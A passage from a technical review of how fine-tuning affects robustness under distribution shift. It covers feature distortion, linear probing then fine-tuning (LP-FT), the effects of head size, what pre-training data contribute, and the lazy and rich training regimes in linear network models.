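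To test the prediction about early stopping, the researchers used the OOD test data to choose the learning rate and stopping point for fine-tuning and the penalty strength for linear probing. The averages rose only to 61.3% for fine-tuning and 67.1% for linear probing. The ranking changed on one dataset, the satellite image collection FMoW, where fine-tuning moved ahead by 40.2% to 37.1%.

### How far did the features move?

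The theory predicts that fine-tuning moves ID features further than OOD features, and that LP-FT moves both much less. Kumar and colleagues measured the distance between each image's features before and after training. These are the average distances for four datasets, multiplied by 100:

| Dataset | Fine-tuning, ID | Fine-tuning, OOD | LP-FT, ID | LP-FT, OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entity-30 | 3.05 | 2.60 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
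| Living-17 | 1.88 | 1.67 | 0.11 | 0.09 |
| DomainNet | 207.6 | 160.0 | 0.19 | 0.18 |
| FMoW | 4.87 | 5.62 | 0.57 | 0.54 |

The first prediction holds for fine-tuning on three of these datasets, but the differences are modest. OOD features moved 77% to 89% as far as ID features, whereas in the linear model, features outside the training subspace do not move at all. On FMoW, OOD features moved further than ID features. The second prediction has stronger support, since LP-FT moved the features about 9 to 1,000 times less than fine-tuning did. Some of that reduction may come from the learning rate, which was often lower for LP-FT.

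The gap between the linear model and the measurements is expected. An unfamiliar image usually lies partly inside the training subspace, so fine-tuning would change its features somewhat even in a linear model. Deep networks also aren't linear, so training on one image can change the features of another even if the two are orthogonal. The theorem therefore suggests a mechanism for deep networks but doesn't prove that it operates in them.

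Distances are also an indirect measure of harm. If training rotates all the features and turns the head to match, every feature vector moves but no prediction changes. Behaviour can also change when the distances between examples do not. *A Step Towards Forgetting* (2026) rotated a network's internal activations, which preserves all these distances, and found that the effect on the network's behaviour depended on the state of the network.

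### When fine-tuning does better

Fine-tuning can be more robust than linear probing if the pre-trained features are weak, because they then need to change. Kumar and colleagues repeated the Living-17 experiment with an older MoCo network whose ImageNet accuracy was 10% worse. Fine-tuning reached 71% OOD accuracy and linear probing 66%. Linear probing had been about 4 points ahead with MoCo-v2, which has better features.

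Fine-tuning can also do better than linear probing when the shift is small, since features adapted to the training data then suit the test data too. On CIFAR-10.1, a test set collected in nearly the same way as CIFAR-10, fine-tuning reached 92.3% accuracy and linear probing 82.7%. Fine-tuning was also slightly ahead on ImageNetV2, a similar re-collection of ImageNet. LP-FT was the most accurate of the three on CIFAR-10.1, at 93.5%, so it can help even when the shift is small.

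In the linear model, the harm also disappears if the pre-trained feature points exactly along the training subspace. With feature weights of (1, 0) in the two-input example, fine-tuning could only rescale the feature, so it would end with the same overall weights as linear probing. Any randomness in the data or in pre-training makes exact alignment very unlikely.

### Why does the size of the head matter?

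The linear analysis explains the success of LP-FT by a starting head that is already close to the ideal one. Tomihari and Sato (2024), in *Understanding Linear Probing then Fine-tuning Language Models from NTK Perspective*, found that a large starting head also helps, because it reduces how far the features move. They used the linear approximation that holds near a network's starting point. Let φ(x) be the features of an input x and V the matrix of head weights at the start of fine-tuning. After one step with learning rate η, the features change by

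Δφ(x) = η Σᵢ Θ(x, xᵢ) Vᵀδᵢ

and the outputs change by

Δf(x) = η Σᵢ [ (φ(x)·φ(xᵢ) + 1) δᵢ + V Θ(x, xᵢ) Vᵀδᵢ ]

The kernel Θ measures how much a parameter change that alters the features of xᵢ also alters those of x. The vector δᵢ is the one-hot label minus the predicted probabilities. The first term in the brackets comes from training the head, and the second from training the features.

Linear probing reduces feature change in two ways. It makes the predictions more accurate, so δᵢ is smaller. It also makes the head V larger. V appears once in the formula for the features but twice in the feature term for the outputs, so doubling V doubles the feature change in a single step but quadruples its effect on the outputs. The network can therefore reach a given output with about half the feature change. Similarly, raising an output by 0.2 takes a feature change of 0.1 with a head weight of 2,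 but only 0.01 with a head weight of 20.

The head grows during linear probing because classifiers usually train on cross-entropy loss, which keeps falling as the scores for correct answers get larger. Fine-tuning can fit the data by changing the features, after which the gradients become small. Linear probing can change only the head, so any reduction in the loss has to come from the head. Tomihari and Sato measured this in RoBERTa, a pre-trained language model, on two tasks that involve judging whether one text follows from another. Probing increased the size of the head from 0.95 to 24.8 on one task and from 0.78 to 31.0 on the other, while fine-tuning hardly changed it.

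They then rescaled the head before the fine-tuning stage. Larger heads almost always led to smaller feature changes, both with and without probing. At the same head size, LP-FT still changed the features less than fine-tuning alone, especially when the head was large. This suggests that accurate starting predictions and a large head each help limit feature changes.

A large head can make a network overconfident. On one of the two tasks, the gap between predicted probability and accuracy averaged 21.2 points for fine-tuning and 21.7 for LP-FT, but the worst gap was 53.1 points for fine-tuning and 64.0 for LP-FT. Temperature scaling, which divides all the output scores by a constant fitted on validation data, reduced the worst gaps to 25.9 points for fine-tuning and 13.9 for LP-FT. It doesn't change which class has the highest score, so accuracy stays the same.

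The analysis also recovers the result that, in a linear model, features at right angles to the training inputs stay fixed. Its main limitation is that it approximates fine-tuning by a single pass of gradient descent near the starting point. A network that learns substantially new features may move too far from that point for the formulas to hold.

### Tests and corrections from 2025 and 2026

Later work has found feature distortion in other settings, but also cases where it is absent or where LP-FT doesn't prevent it. *A Closer Look at Personalized Fine-Tuning in Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (Chen, Ghoukasian et al., 2025) studied institutions, such as hospitals, that train a shared model without pooling their data and then each fine-tune it on their own. In the experiments, longer fine-tuning kept or improved accuracy on an institution's own data but reduced accuracy on the other institutions'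 data. Lower learning rates, sparser updates and a penalty on moving away from the shared model did not prevent this loss.

Across seven datasets, Chen and colleagues report that LP-FT gave the best balance between the two accuracies. They also extended the two-layer linear theory to institutions whose correct answers follow different rules. Each institution starts from the shared model's trained head, so their results extend the original explanation beyond random heads. A trained head can also cause distortion if it fits the new training data poorly enough that fine-tuning changes the head and the features together.

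In networks for EEG, a recording of the brain's electrical activity from the scalp, the effect of fine-tuning depended on the pre-trained model. *EEG Foundation Models Need Channel Adaptation, but Fixed Channel Mappings Often Suffice* (2026) compared full fine-tuning with a probe on frozen features in 109 conditions, and fine-tuning did worse in 28. EEGPT lost accuracy in 19 of its 24 conditions, and by 5.1 points on average over all 24. CBraMod gained in 19 of 25, by an average of 5.9 points. The paper attributes EEGPT's losses to feature distortion, but it did not test LP-FT or any other remedy, so the cause remains uncertain.

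Kumar and colleagues expected the gap between linear probing and fine-tuning to grow as pre-trained features improved. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025) gives a similar theoretical result. Its linear model learns features one at a time during pre-training, and features it hasn't yet learned stay at zero during fine-tuning. Longer pre-training therefore leaves more features that fine-tuning on a different task can disturb. The result concerns damage to performance on the pre-training task, which is related to, but different from, OOD accuracy on the new task.

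Both this model and the one behind the distortion theorem are linear. *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning* (Anguita, Locatello and colleagues, 2026) points out that such theories are usually about networks with a single output. These networks favour the same solutions whether training barely changes the features or adapts them to the task, so the theories can't show how that difference affects fine-tuning.

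*Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (Boursier and Flammarion, 2026) gives a more direct correction, using a task that needs all the features from pre-training plus one new feature. Linear probing can't find the right head for this task because it increases the weights on the old features to make up for the missing one. With 20 orthogonal old features and unlimited Gaussian data, each old head weight comes out about 4% too large. Once fine-tuning starts to learn the new feature, these weights have to come down again and the old features change along with them, so LP-FT only delays distortion in this setting.

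Boursier and Flammarion tested this in a small ReLU network with 20 old features, 500 input coordinates and 4,000 training examples. To measure distortion, they refitted the head to the pre-training task and recorded the remaining error, so feature changes that a new head can undo don't count. LP-FT's test error was low at first but then rose, and it ended with about as much distortion as ordinary fine-tuning. Training the head much faster than the features, or penalising changes to the feature weights, kept distortion low and gave much smaller test errors, though both methods needed more training. The test data came from the same distribution as the training data, so the experiment shows damage to the features but not a loss of OOD accuracy.

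Kumar and colleagues had tried similar methods on Living-17 and found the opposite ranking. LP-FT reached 82.6% OOD accuracy, compared with 80.4% for fine-tuning with a ten times higher learning rate for the head and 80.0% for fine-tuning with a penalty on changes to the feature weights. Linear probing alone reached 96.5% ID accuracy, so the pre-trained features probably already had most of what the task needed.

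## Which distribution shifts does pre-training help with?

Fine-tuning can reduce the robustness gained from pre-training, but for some shifts pre-training adds little robustness. Cohen-Wang and colleagues compared 133 publicly available classifiers whose final training task was ImageNet. Of these, 78 started from random weights and 55 from pre-trained weights. The largest pre-trained model had a billion parameters and was trained on two billion image-text pairs.

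The researchers fitted a trend to the 78 models trained from scratch, then measured each pre-trained model's effective robustness relative to that trend. On ImageNet Sketch, which consists of drawings of ImageNet's classes, some pre-trained models were far above the trend. On ImageNet-V2, a new test set collected to closely match the original, none was more than 1.80 percentage points above it.

To explain the difference, they propose the rule of thumb that pre-training can help a model extrapolate but doesn't correct biases in the fine-tuning data. The rule extends their theorem about the starting weights of linear classifiers. The comparison of 133 models can't establish the rule, because the models differ in architecture, size and training method as well as starting weights.

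### Four artificial shifts

For a more controlled test, Cohen-Wang and colleagues altered ImageNet to create two in-support shifts and two out-of-support shifts.

| Shift | Type | What changes | Effective robustness from pre-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious tint | In-support | A tint goes with the label in training but not in testing | Close to zero |
| Class frequency | In-support | Some classes become more common and others rarer | Close to zero |
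| Unseen tint | Out-of-support | Only the test images have a random tint | Substantial |
| Flip | Out-of-support | Only the test images are upside down | Substantial |

All the models used the same vision transformer architecture. The pre-trained ones started from either CLIP or AugReg, a model trained with data augmentation and regularisation. The researchers fine-tuned each in three ways, including LP-FT. Effective robustness stayed close to zero when they made the biases in the two in-support shifts stronger or weaker. Since the researchers controlled both the shift and the starting weights, this is causal evidence for the rule, though only for two pre-trained models and one architecture.

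The researchers separated familiar from unfamiliar images in natural shifts by training another classifier to tell ImageNet images from shifted ones and using it to estimate which shifted images could have come from ImageNet. On ImageNet Sketch and on ImageNet-R, a collection of paintings, sculptures and cartoons, pre-trained models had much higher effective robustness on the images that looked unlike ImageNet. This evidence is correlational because the two groups may also differ in other ways, such as how hard they are to classify.

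On ImageNet-V2, effective robustness was very low in both groups. The researchers suggest that accuracy drops on ImageNet-V2 mainly because it contains more hard examples, so better extrapolation would help little. This explanation is plausible, but it makes the rule harder to test, because the separating classifier can label an image as unfamiliar even when the image doesn't require the kind of extrapolation that pre-training helps with.

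### Can pre-training make a misleading feature easier to use?

Whether pre-training can help with a biased dataset depends on whether the dataset contains exceptions to the bias. Take cats indoors and dogs outdoors as an example. Let a be +1 for a cat and −1 for a dog, and let s be +1 indoors and −1 outdoors. Suppose pre-training has produced two features, αa and βs. We train a linear head on these features to predict a, starting from zero weights and using squared loss and equal numbers of cats and dogs.

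If every training cat is indoors and every training dog outdoors, a and s are always equal, so the data can't show which one determines the label. The head weights end up proportional to α and β, and the output for an outdoor cat is

(α² − β²) / (α² + β²)

When the animal feature is twice as large as the setting feature, this is 0.6, and the model correctly predicts a cat. When the setting feature is twice as large, it is −0.6, and the model predicts a dog. Pre-training therefore determines whether the model relies on the misleading feature. This doesn't contradict the rule, because the training distribution contains no outdoor cats, which makes the shift out-of-support by Cohen-Wang and colleagues' definition, although most people would also call the dataset biased.

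If one cat in ten is outdoors and one dog in ten is indoors, the shift becomes in-support, and the loss has a single minimum, where the head ignores the setting. The sizes of the two features no longer affect where training ends, but they still affect the model's predictions along the way. The model classifies outdoor cats correctly from the first step if the animal feature is larger, but misclassifies them until the training loss has fallen by about 90% if the setting feature is larger. Pre-training can therefore still matter for an in-support shift if training stops early. A large network may also fit the exceptions by memorising them, after which further training does little to reduce its reliance on the setting.

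Cohen-Wang and colleagues report that Tu and colleagues argued in 2020 that pre-trained language models cope better with spurious correlations when they can generalise from the few training examples in which those correlations don't hold. Cohen-Wang and colleagues regard this as a form of extrapolation. If so, pre-training can indirectly reduce the harm from a biased dataset without contradicting the rule, and "pre-training doesn't help with bias" overstates the rule.

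### Shifts that need both remedies

In the satellite image collection FMoW, the training images date from 2002 to 2012 and the shifted test images from 2016 and 2017. Some regions are also underrepresented, and models tend to do worse on them. Cohen-Wang and colleagues therefore measured accuracy on the later images in the region where the model did worst. To score well, a model must both extrapolate in time and avoid regional bias.

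Researchers combined pre-training with deep feature reweighting, which retrains only the head on data with equal numbers of examples from each group. Each method alone gave some effective robustness, and the combination gave the most. Over 64 trials, the two methods corrected errors on largely different images, and the combination corrected most of the errors that either one corrected alone. These results don't directly show that the errors pre-training corrected were due to the passage of time.

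Another way to combine the two is to remove the bias from the fine-tuning data. The researchers tried this on CelebA, a dataset of celebrity face photographs, with the task of telling blond hair from other colours. In the dataset, 24% of the women are blond but only 2% of the men, so a model can do well by relying on gender and then fail on blond men. Fine-tuning CLIP on the full dataset gave very little effective robustness over training from scratch.

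A much smaller dataset paired each real face with a copy edited to change only the hair colour to the other class, so gender and age could not predict the label. Fine-tuning CLIP on only 64 of these images gave high accuracy and more robustness than fine-tuning on all of CelebA, even though the 64 images showed only women and the robustness measure included men.

Networks trained from scratch on the edited images also had high effective robustness, but their accuracy was much lower, even when they were trained on many more examples. The edited data removed the bias, and pre-training let the model learn the task from few images and apply it to men. Balancing the number of images from each group worked less well than editing.

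### Robustness that appears and then fades

The results from the ImageNet comparison and the artificial shifts come from models that had finished fine-tuning. In 2021, Andreassen and colleagues tracked models throughout fine-tuning, and their results complicate the rule. They used networks pre-trained on ImageNet, on a larger version of it with about 21,000 classes, or on JFT, Google's internal collection of 300 million images. Only these pre-trained networks showed the peak in effective robustness partway through fine-tuning. Randomly initialised networks had no significant effective robustness at any point in training.

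On ImageNet-V2, effective robustness had vanished by the end of fine-tuning, which fits the low values that Cohen-Wang and colleagues later found. The same network kept some effective robustness on ImageNet-R and on ObjectNet, a set of photographs with unusual viewpoints and backgrounds. But the earlier peak on ImageNet-V2 means that pre-training can provide effective robustness, at least for a time, even on images that closely resemble the training data. A strict version of the rule would not predict this.

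At their peak, these models also made different predictions from standard classifiers. They correctly classified 10% of the images that every other model in the comparison got wrong.

Feature distortion can't fully explain the loss of effective robustness. CLIP had high effective robustness on ImageNet-V2 when it classified images from text descriptions of the classes, without any ImageNet training, but none when researchers trained a new head on its frozen features. The features were the same in both cases, so training the head must have been enough to remove the advantage. Andreassen and colleagues tried several ways to keep effective robustness high as ImageNet accuracy rose, but none worked.

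### The largest pre-training sets and the largest losses

Andreassen and colleagues fine-tuned on ImageNet and CIFAR-10, which both have many training images. Hwang, Cheung and colleagues (2024) examined smaller fine-tuning sets in *Large Pretraining Datasets Don't Guarantee Robustness after Fine-Tuning in Image Classification*. Their Robustness Inheritance Benchmark has eight datasets related to ImageNet, including sketches, cartoons and corrupted photographs. For each dataset, they fine-tuned a model on it and measured how the model's accuracy on the other seven changed.

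The table below gives the average changes, in percentage points, for vision transformers of the same design. All models had already trained on ImageNet after the pre-training listed.

| First pre-training data | Fine-tuning | Linear probing | LP-FT |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, with augmentation | +1.3 | +0.7 | +2.3 |
| ImageNet-21K (14 million images), with augmentation | −5.5 | −0.3 | −2.6 |
| OpenAI's 400 million image–text pairs | −38.0 | −2.0 | −36.9 |
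| LAION-2B (2 billion image–text pairs) | −38.1 | −2.0 | −37.1 |

The two models pre-trained on the most data started with the highest average accuracy and ended with the lowest. LP-FT barely reduced this drop, perhaps because these models already had heads trained on ImageNet and gained little from training the head separately.

Much of the collapse depended on the training recipe. The figures in the table come from stochastic gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.001. With AdamW, a version of Adam with weight decay, and a learning rate of 0.00001, the LAION-2B model lost only 4.8 points instead of 38.1. The OpenAI and LAION-2B models were still the two least robust.

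The table can't separate the amount of pre-training data from the type of pre-training. The last two models learned by matching images to text, known as contrastive pre-training, while the first two learned from class labels. A comparison among CLIP models of a single design gives better evidence about scale:

| Pre-training data | Average accuracy before fine-tuning | Average change after fine-tuning |
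|---|---|---|
| LAION-100M | 38.6% | −7.3 points |
| LAION-400M | 42.6% | −23.8 points |
| LAION-2B | 48.7% | −33.0 points |

Fine-tuning on a collection of 196 types of car had a similar effect. The average accuracy of the LAION-2B model on the eight ImageNet-related datasets fell from 48.7% to 4.8%, while that of the LAION-100M model fell from 38.6% to 28.6%. These were existing models, so they may have differed in more than the amount of data. The class-label models did not collapse, but their largest pre-training set was far smaller than LAION-2B, so it is unclear whether they would have at the same scale.

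The effect of the fine-tuning set's size is easier to establish because Hwang and colleagues varied it directly. They fine-tuned the LAION-2B model on subsets of ImageNet with different numbers of images per class. Accuracy fell further with fewer images, both on ImageNet and on the shifted datasets. The drop persisted when they changed the learning rate or the length of training.

In the hair-colour experiment, CLIP did well after fine-tuning on only 64 images, so a small fine-tuning set is not always harmful. But the task was only to sort faces into two classes. The benchmark tests whether a model can still recognise many classes across several styles of image, an ability that is much easier to damage.

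Hwang and colleagues also looked for the collapse inside the network. In the models with the largest pre-training sets, one layer in the transformer's sixth block changed especially strongly during fine-tuning. Freezing that layer increased the average loss from 38.1 to 50.1 points, so the layer's change accompanied the collapse but probably did not cause it.

### What makes pre-training data useful?

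Pre-training on more data can improve robustness up to a point. Andreassen and colleagues pre-trained networks on random fractions of JFT and then fine-tuned them on CIFAR-10. Peak effective robustness rose with the fraction and then levelled off. They suspect this was because every network was pre-trained for the same number of steps, which was too few to benefit fully from the largest fractions. Because the fractions were random samples of the same dataset, the experiment isolates the effect of quantity.

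The effect of diversity is less clear. The peak was also higher with ImageNet's 21,000-class version than with ImageNet, and higher still with JFT, but each of these datasets is both larger and more diverse than the one before. Hwang and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Ramanujan and colleagues that varied size and diversity separately and found that more pre-training images improved robustness on a group of natural shifts, while more variety within each class had a limited effect.

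The pre-training data also have to suit the task. In *Benchmarking Low-Shot Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts*, Singh, Sarangmath and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned models on thousands or tens of thousands of labelled images. They used wildlife photographs from automatic cameras and tissue images from hospitals, and tested the models on images from both familiar and new camera locations or hospitals. DINO, which was pre-trained on ImageNet photographs without labels, was more accurate than CLIP on both familiar and shifted images, although CLIP had learned from about 400 million image–text pairs.

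CLIP generally kept its advantage on ImageNet and when the full training sets were available. DINO and CLIP also differ in training method, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the pre-training data. In practice, a model's robustness to shifts of ImageNet may be a poor guide to its robustness on wildlife or tissue images, at least when labelled images are scarce.

Pre-training data may also overlap with the test data. In the comparison by Hwang and colleagues, the LAION-2B model was more accurate than the augmented ImageNet-21K model on most of the shifted datasets before fine-tuning. On artificially corrupted photographs, however, the LAION-2B model reached 63.0% and the ImageNet-21K model 66.5%. The augmentation of ImageNet-21K had included some of the same corruptions, such as changes in brightness and contrast, so that model had already been trained on them.

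The same problem could affect the evidence on extrapolation. Cohen-Wang and colleagues define a shift as out-of-support relative to the fine-tuning data. Sketches are out-of-support by that definition, but a set of two billion web images may well contain many of them. High effective robustness on sketches would then show that the model retained something it had already learned, which is useful but different from handling a style of image it had never seen. The flipped images may be a better test, since upside-down photographs are presumably rarer on the web.

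### Can the weights reveal how robust a model is?

Pre-training might leave a general sign of robustness in a network's weights. Bae, Yoo and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Shapes Spectral Structure*, looked for one in the singular values of the weight matrices. One of their measures is the stable rank, the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest squared singular value. A low stable rank means that a few directions dominate. For example, a matrix with singular values 3, 1, 1 and 1 has a stable rank of 12/9, or about 1.3, while a matrix with four equal singular values has a stable rank of 4.

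Across 116 models for language, images, proteins and other data, the average correlation between a single spectral measure and the drop in accuracy under a shift was only 0.245 in size. Dividing the models into 15 groups by architecture and pre-training method, and choosing a separate measure for each group, raised the average correlation to 0.824, though its direction differed between groups.

This evidence is correlational and weaker than the average suggests. The groups contained only 5 to 16 models, and choosing the best of several measures for so few models can produce a high correlation by chance. Parameter count alone gave an average correlation of 0.686 and did at least as well as the chosen measure in six groups. Bae and colleagues also recorded predictions for three new model families before testing them. All three predictions were in the right direction, but two were tested by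 comparing only two models each.

In 22 language models, keeping only the 64 strongest directions in the features reduced the accuracy drop under a shift by 24% and retained 87.5% of in-distribution accuracy. However, a model with lower in-distribution accuracy has less accuracy to lose, so a smaller drop doesn't necessarily mean higher effective robustness.

In another experiment, Bae and colleagues modified four layers selected using their measure, which worked better than modifying random layers in nine of ten language models. According to their theory, this should have concentrated the features in fewer directions, but in the two cases they measured, the features became less concentrated. The modifications did change the accuracy drop, but apparently through a different mechanism from the one the theory proposes.

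### Is the benefit in the attention?

A vision transformer divides an image into patches, and its attention maps determine how much each patch draws on information from the others. *What Does Attention Transfer Transfer?* (Ponnock, 2026) tested whether the benefit of pre-training comes from these maps. A "student" network received either the weights of a pre-trained "teacher" or only its attention maps. Students given only the maps started from random weights and learned to imitate the maps while learning the task, so they had to develop their own features.

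The students copied the teacher's attention almost perfectly, ending up on average 97 times closer to it than students fine-tuned from the teacher's weights. Ponnock measured robustness as accuracy on shifted images divided by accuracy on familiar ones, averaged over four test sets. Unlike effective robustness, this ratio doesn't adjust for the trend between the two accuracies.

| Student | Robustness ratio in three runs |
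|---|---|
| Random start | 0.417–0.420 |
| Copied attention, training stopped early | 0.437–0.478 |
| Copied attention, full training | 0.485–0.490 |
| Teacher's weights | 0.491–0.496 |

With early stopping, copying the attention seemed to give only part of the benefit. Full training brought the gap below Ponnock's preset threshold of 0.01 in two of three runs. Robustness developed later than accuracy, so stopping based on accuracy had ended training too soon. Andreassen and colleagues observed the opposite, a decline in robustness, but the two studies define robustness differently, which explains at least part of the contrast.

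Copying attention therefore had a causal effect on this ratio, but the effect may have come through the features the students learned along the way. Keeping the teacher's attention can't be necessary, since the students that started from the teacher's weights drifted far from its attention and were still slightly more robust. On artificially corrupted images, the students with copied attention did slightly worse than the only randomly initialised student that was tested.

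Ponnock also altered the attention directly by penalising students whose patches all attended to the same places. This had no detectable effect on robustness. With only three runs per setting, the experiment could have missed an effect of a few percentage points, and it changed only one property of the attention. Ponnock concludes that the remaining difference probably comes from the features, though the study didn't measure them directly.

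### Freezing the features in a model of airflow

In *How Does Distribution Shift Shape Pretraining Gains in Neural PDE Surrogates?*, Pochinapeddi, Kanchi and colleagues (2026) tested the features themselves outside image classification. They used a surrogate, a neural network that approximates solutions to differential equations that are slow to compute numerically, to predict the flow of air around a wing's cross-section. They pre-trained it on 254,909 simulations of one family of wing shapes and fine-tuned it on another family. One version of the new task used the same physical model, and the other added a model of where smooth flow turns turbulent.

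Before fine-tuning, the network's predictions of lift were barely better than always predicting zero, so pre-training alone did not let it extrapolate to the new shapes. But it did reduce the number of new simulations needed. With 1,000 new simulations, the pre-trained network was as accurate as one trained from scratch on 3.25 times as many when only the shapes changed, and 2.58 times as many when the physics changed too. With 5,000, the ratios were 1.56 and 1.86, so the saving was then larger when the physics changed too.

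A larger shift therefore doesn't reduce the value of pre-training by a fixed amount. The benefit also depends on the choice of new simulations. Spreading 1,000 simulations over more wing shapes, with fewer flow conditions for each, raised the data saving from 3.3 to 4.0 times when only the shapes changed. When the physics changed as well, the saving rose only from 2.6 to 2.7 times, which is within the variation between runs. The experiment doesn't measure robustness to a further shift after fine-tuning, because the test shapes, though new, came from the same family as the fine-tuning shapes.

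To find out how much the pre-trained features contributed, Pochinapeddi and colleagues froze all the pre-trained weights and trained only a small added module with 5% as many parameters. This achieved 83% of full fine-tuning's improvement over training from scratch, and the remaining 17% required changing the pre-trained weights. The same module attached to a frozen random network had an error of 0.1117, compared with 0.0412 on the pre-trained features and 0.0537 for training from scratch, so the module could not have produced the gain alone. This is causal evidence that most of the benefit came from the pre-trained features, although the experiment used only one sample of training data.

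## When does training reuse old features and when does it learn new ones?

In the airflow experiment, the network got most of the benefit of pre-training with its features frozen, but getting the rest required changing them. The size of a network's starting weights strongly affects how much its features change during training. Large starting weights favour lazy training, in which the features barely change and the network mostly recombines the ones it started with. Small starting weights favour rich training, in which the features adapt to the task.

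### Why large weights make training lazy

Suppose a network with one input x computes (w₊² − w₋²)x. Both weights start at the same value α, so the output starts at zero whatever α is. The only training example has input 1 and target 1. With α = 10, training raises w₊ to 10.025 and lowers w₋ to 9.975, a change of 0.25% in each. With α = 0.1, w₊ has to grow tenfold, to about 1.

The slope of the output with respect to w₊ is 2w₊x, so it hardly changes in the first run and grows tenfold in the second. Because the linearised-network formula assumes constant slopes, it describes the first run almost exactly but fails for the second.

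*Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models* (Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues, 2020) builds on a more general result by Chizat and colleagues about models in which multiplying all the parameters by a constant multiplies the output by a fixed power of that constant. Under some technical conditions, training such a model becomes lazy as the scale of its initial parameters grows, whatever its width. Earlier work had linked lazy training to very wide networks, but even in the limit of infinite width, whether training is lazy depends on how the initial scale changes with width.

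### Small weights everywhere or a few large ones

A diagonal linear network gives every input coordinate its own pair of weights, so the overall weight on coordinate i is βᵢ = w₊ᵢ² − w₋ᵢ². It can compute exactly the same functions as ordinary linear regression, but gradient descent can choose a different solution. If every weight starts at α and there is one training input x, then throughout training

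βᵢ = 2α² sinh(s·xᵢ)

where s measures the error signal accumulated so far. The function sinh is nearly linear for small values and exponential for large ones. With a large α, a small s is enough to fit the data, so the weights grow in proportion to the inputs, as they do in ordinary regression. With a small α, s has to become large, and the coordinate with the larger input outgrows the other exponentially.

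The table shows the result for the training input (2, 1) with target 2.

| Starting scale α | Final weights | Output on (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | (0.995, 0.010) | 0.010 |
| 0.1 | (0.952, 0.097) | 0.097 |
| 1 | (0.803, 0.394) | 0.394 |
| Very large | (0.8, 0.4) | 0.4 |

All four solutions fit the training example. The last, called the minimum-norm solution, has the smallest L2 norm (length). As α shrinks, the solution approaches (1, 0), which has the smallest L1 norm (the sum of the weights' absolute values). Minimising the L1 norm tends to give sparse solutions, in which most weights are zero.

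Woodworth and colleagues prove that the same transition happens with any number of examples, as long as training fits them perfectly. The transition matters most when the true rule is sparse. If the rule uses only r of d coordinates, the minimum-L1 solution needs on the order of r log d examples, while the minimum-L2 solution needs on the order of d. A moderately large α is enough to come very close to the L2 solution, but coming close to the L1 solution can require an exponentially small α, so practical networks may never be fully rich.

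The balance between layers also matters. *On the Implicit Bias of Initialization Shape* (2021) describes it with a number s between −1 and 1, where 0 means that the two layers start equally large. The ratio α/(1 − s²) controls the transition, where α is now the paper's own measure of scale. With α = 0.01, the ratio is 0.01 for balanced layers but 0.50 for s = 0.99, so a network with small but very unbalanced weights can still train lazily.

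### From generalising to memorising

With some activation functions, larger initial weights can stop a network from generalising at all. In *Extreme Memorization via Scale of Initialization*, Mehta, Cutkosky and Neyshabur (2021) trained a two-layer network with a sine activation on CIFAR-10 and two other image datasets. They varied only σ, the standard deviation of the first layer's initial weights, and used no weight decay. As σ grew, training accuracy still reached 100%, but test accuracy fell to chance.

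Their explanation uses the kernel, which measures how far fitting one image changes the output on another. If the first layer stays near its starting values, the kernel for two images x and x′ is roughly proportional to

exp(−σ²‖x − x′‖²/2)

For two images a distance of 1 apart, this factor is 0.61 when σ = 1 and about 0.000004 when σ = 5. At the larger scale, learning one cat photograph has almost no effect on the output for another. The large scale is therefore harmful both because it keeps the first layer near its initial weights and because it makes the layer's initial features nearly useless for generalising.

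The second problem is milder in ReLU networks, because scaling up a ReLU layer's weights only scales up its output. Their test accuracy also fell in the experiments, but by less, and then levelled off. These tests all used images like those in the training data, so they show that scale alone can determine whether a network generalises, but not how scale affects robustness to distribution shift.

### What fine-tuning inherits in a diagonal network

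Anguita and colleagues analyse pre-training followed by fine-tuning in diagonal linear networks. Each coordinate has a positive and a negative pathway, each with a first-layer weight w and a readout weight v. After pre-training, the researchers reset the first-layer weights so that the two pathways cancel, and set all the readout weights to a chosen value γ. This returns the network's output to zero, so fine-tuning starts with only the sizes of the first-layer weights from pre-training and none of the predictions.

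Two more settings describe the weights before pre-training. The absolute scale is c = w² + v², and the relative scale is λ = (w² − v²)/c. The relative scale ranges from −1, when all the weight is in the readout, to 1, when it is all in the first layer.

Fine-tuning reaches the solution that fits the new data with the lowest total penalty. A coordinate with fine-tuned weight z adds the penalty

q(z) = (√k/4) · [1 − √(1 + 4z²/k) + (2z/√k) · arcsinh(2z/√k)]

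where k depends on the coordinate's pre-trained weight β_PT. When γ = 0,

√k = 2c(1 + λ)(1 + √(1 + (β_PT/c)²))

A larger k lowers the penalty for using a coordinate. With c = 0.01 and λ = 0, a coordinate with a pre-trained weight of 1 has k ≈ 4.08, while one that pre-training left unused has k = 0.0016. The penalty for a fine-tuned weight of 1 is about 0.23 for the first coordinate and about 1.81 for the second. The first row of the table shows this case, and the other rows show how changing the settings affects it.

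| Absolute scale c | Relative scale λ | Cost on a used coordinate | Cost on an unused coordinate | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0 | 0.23 | 1.81 | 7.8 |
| 0.01 | −0.99 | 2.15 | 4.11 | 1.9 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.0125 | 0.0125 | 1.0 |

The ratio of the penalties matters more than their sizes, because multiplying every penalty by the same number doesn't change which solution has the lowest total penalty. With a large absolute scale, pre-training leaves almost no preference between old and new coordinates. A strongly negative relative scale weakens the preference but doesn't remove it.

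Suppose the only fine-tuning example has input (1, 1) and target 1, and pre-training used the first coordinate but not the second. With the settings in the first row, the final weights are about 0.98 and 0.02. Both coordinates have the same value in this example, so the preference for the first comes entirely from pre-training.

### Four fine-tuning regimes

The penalty can favour sparse solutions, coordinates that pre-training used, or both to some degree. Anguita and colleagues distinguish four regimes and compare them on three kinds of task.

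| Regime | Settings that lead to it | Penalty | Task it suits best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rich, independent of pre-training | λ near −1, γ near 0 | L1 norm | A sparse task that needs only new features |
| Lazy, dependent on pre-training | c near 0, λ near 1 | Squared weights, each divided by the size of the pre-trained weight | A task that needs the same features as pre-training |
| Lazy, independent of pre-training | Very large c or γ | L2 norm | None of the three |
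| Rich, dependent on pre-training | Small c and γ, intermediate λ | Between the first two | A task that needs a small subset of the old features |

No setting maximises both the preference for sparse solutions and the preference for old features. The fourth regime is a compromise that lets the network start from the old features and then discard those the new task doesn't need.

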